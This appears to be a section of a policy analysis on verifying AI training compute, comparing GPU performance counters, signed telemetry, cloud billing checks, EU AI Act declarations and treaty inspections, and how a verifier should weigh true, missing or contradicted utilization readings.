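A power meter measures computation only indirectly. Its readings may show that a cluster is training a model, but they give only a wide range for the amount of work. Inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous, and a country may not want foreign inspectors or instruments in its most sensitive data centres.

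A regulator who must act within the next five years can choose only between adapted counters and outside measurement. Outside measurement is better where the owner has a strong reason to lie, because the verifier can control the instrument. Adapted counters are more useful where the law can already compel a developer to keep honest records, because the counters can measure the amount of work.

New hardware is still worth developing for treaties, but delay is risky. Ansari notes that governments can impose a design on the world's AI chips only while a few companies make nearly all of them, and China is working to end that concentration.

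### What a trustworthy read path needs

Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for using their training classifier against a machine's owner:

- **Protected reading.** The monitoring program gets its values from a source that the owner cannot alter, such as a protected area of the GPU.
- **Signed transmission.** A key built into the hardware signs the readings, with safeguards against sending old ones again.
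- **Verified monitoring software.** The verifier gets proof that the program and its classifier are the approved versions.

The signature is most useful if the GPU adds it before the reading reaches the host, because a signature that the host adds later proves only what the host sent. If the GPU signs the reading, the driver, libraries and tools could still lose it but could not alter it without invalidating the signature. If each reading also had a serial number, the verifier would notice any that did not arrive.

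Rahman and Tajdari designed these conditions for a system that detects training. A verifier who wants to compare a total with a legal threshold needs several more things. The table lists everything the verifier needs and shows how much of it exists.

| Requirement | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Protected reading | NVIDIA signs the GSP firmware, but the readings go to a driver that the owner can replace |
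| Signed transmission | GPUs sign attestation reports but not telemetry |
| Verified monitoring software | Possible in a confidential virtual machine, but CC-On disables the counters |
| A permanent total of work done | NVIDIA documents none |
| A complete list of GPUs | Purchase records and inspections; attestation can prove a minimum number |
| Records that link each job to a model | The developer's own files |
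| A signer whom both sides trust | NVIDIA, for many domestic regulators; nobody obvious, for a treaty |

NVIDIA could meet the first two requirements without any government's help by building on keys and firmware that its chips already have. The last three would still need to be met even if every GPU had a perfect meter.

### The same reading in four situations

Suppose a verifier receives a report that the 10,000 GPUs in the example ran at 15% utilization. The figure's value as evidence depends on who controlled it and what they stood to gain.

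| Situation | Who controls the software | Worth of the reading by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider checks a tenant | The provider | Strong |
| A developer makes a declaration backed by penalties | The developer | Moderate, but weak near the threshold |
| An inspector examines a suspected violator | The suspect | Weak |
| Rival governments verify a treaty | The government under inspection, or companies within its reach | Very weak |

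A cloud provider has good reason to trust its own readings, unless the tenant has administrator rights or uses confidential mode. It may not need counters to notice a large job. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak would take about 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a provider could use its billing records to flag any customer who approached that many hours. Ansari describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers would issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold without looking at a customer's code or data.

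The provider's reading covers only its own machines. If a customer divided the example run equally among three providers, each would see about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. A regulator would need some way to know that the three customers were the same company, and would then have to add the figures together.

A developer's declaration gets most of its value as evidence from the law, which allows fines for supplying misleading information in response to a formal request. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A fine can reach 3% of global annual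 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A false declaration would have to agree with training logs, electricity bills and the recollections of the staff who worked on the model. Most developers also have little to gain from falsifying a declaration, because crossing the EU threshold brings extra duties but no ban. They are more tempted when a small change in reported utilization would avoid those duties, and small changes are the hardest to detect. The Commission should therefore give more weight to a declared total of 10²⁴ FLOP than to one of 9.5 × 10²⁴.

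Once a regulator suspects a violation, the owner has a stronger motive to lie and still controls the software. An inspector could get more trustworthy readings of current work by starting some of the machines from the inspector's own disk, with an unmodified driver and tools, but would still depend on the rest of each machine. This could not recover last month's counts, because performance counters don't store them. For that period, readings that the owner sent to the regulator before the suspicion arose would be more useful.

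In a treaty between rivals, the owner of the chips may have a government's resources. Ansari considers it implausible that even a government would open and alter thousands of chips one by one, but a government could interfere with a whole production run at the factory. Ansari also judges that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed. For now, a treaty could use counter readings only as declarations that inspectors check by other means.

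### True, missing and contradicted readings

A verifier also has to decide what to conclude from each possible result. In the table, a "true" reading is one the verifier has good independent reason to believe.

| Situation | True reading | Missing reading | Contradicted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and tenant | A conclusion about the tenant's use of that provider's GPUs | A check of the provider's own logs, then a question to the tenant | A demand that the tenant explain the job, or suspension under the contract |
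| Declaration | Acceptance of the utilization figure, subject to a check of the other factors | A request for records, and an estimate from the cluster's capacity | A formal request for information, and a fine if the developer misled the regulator |
| Suspected violator | A conclusion about the GPUs and period that it covers | A wider search, but no finding of guilt | Further investigation, with the outside measurement as the main evidence |
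| Treaty | Support for a declaration about the listed GPUs | Whatever response the treaty sets for a reporting failure | A request for an inspection |

If the 15% reading were true and the developer had used 16-bit arithmetic, the 10,000 GPUs would have performed about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That would support the claim that this run stayed below the threshold, but it would not rule out a second cluster or synthetic data that the developer generated elsewhere.

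Without the reading, the regulator would know only the cluster's maximum of 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. The missing reading would not be evidence that the developer crossed the threshold, since monitoring often stops for innocent reasons. A law or treaty can require complete records, with an allowance for ordinary maintenance, so that the regulator doesn't have to prove a motive. An owner whose records had gaps beyond the allowance would then be in breach, whatever the GPUs had been doing.

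A contradiction is more informative. Suppose the Commission evaluated the finished model and found that it had 200 billion parameters, all used for every token. If the developer's training records showed 17 trillion tokens, the architecture formula would give about 2.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to a utilization of about 40%. This total is more than two and a half times the total from the 15% reading and far outside the 30% margin.

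At least one of the figures must be wrong, but the developer might not have lied. In measurements at RWTH Aachen, one GPM metric differed from a profiler's by an average of 28 percentage points, and the gap here is only 25. The Commission would first have to ask which metric the developer had used and whether it included idle time. If the answers didn't explain the gap, the Commission could act on the numbers of parameters and tokens and disregard the counter reading.
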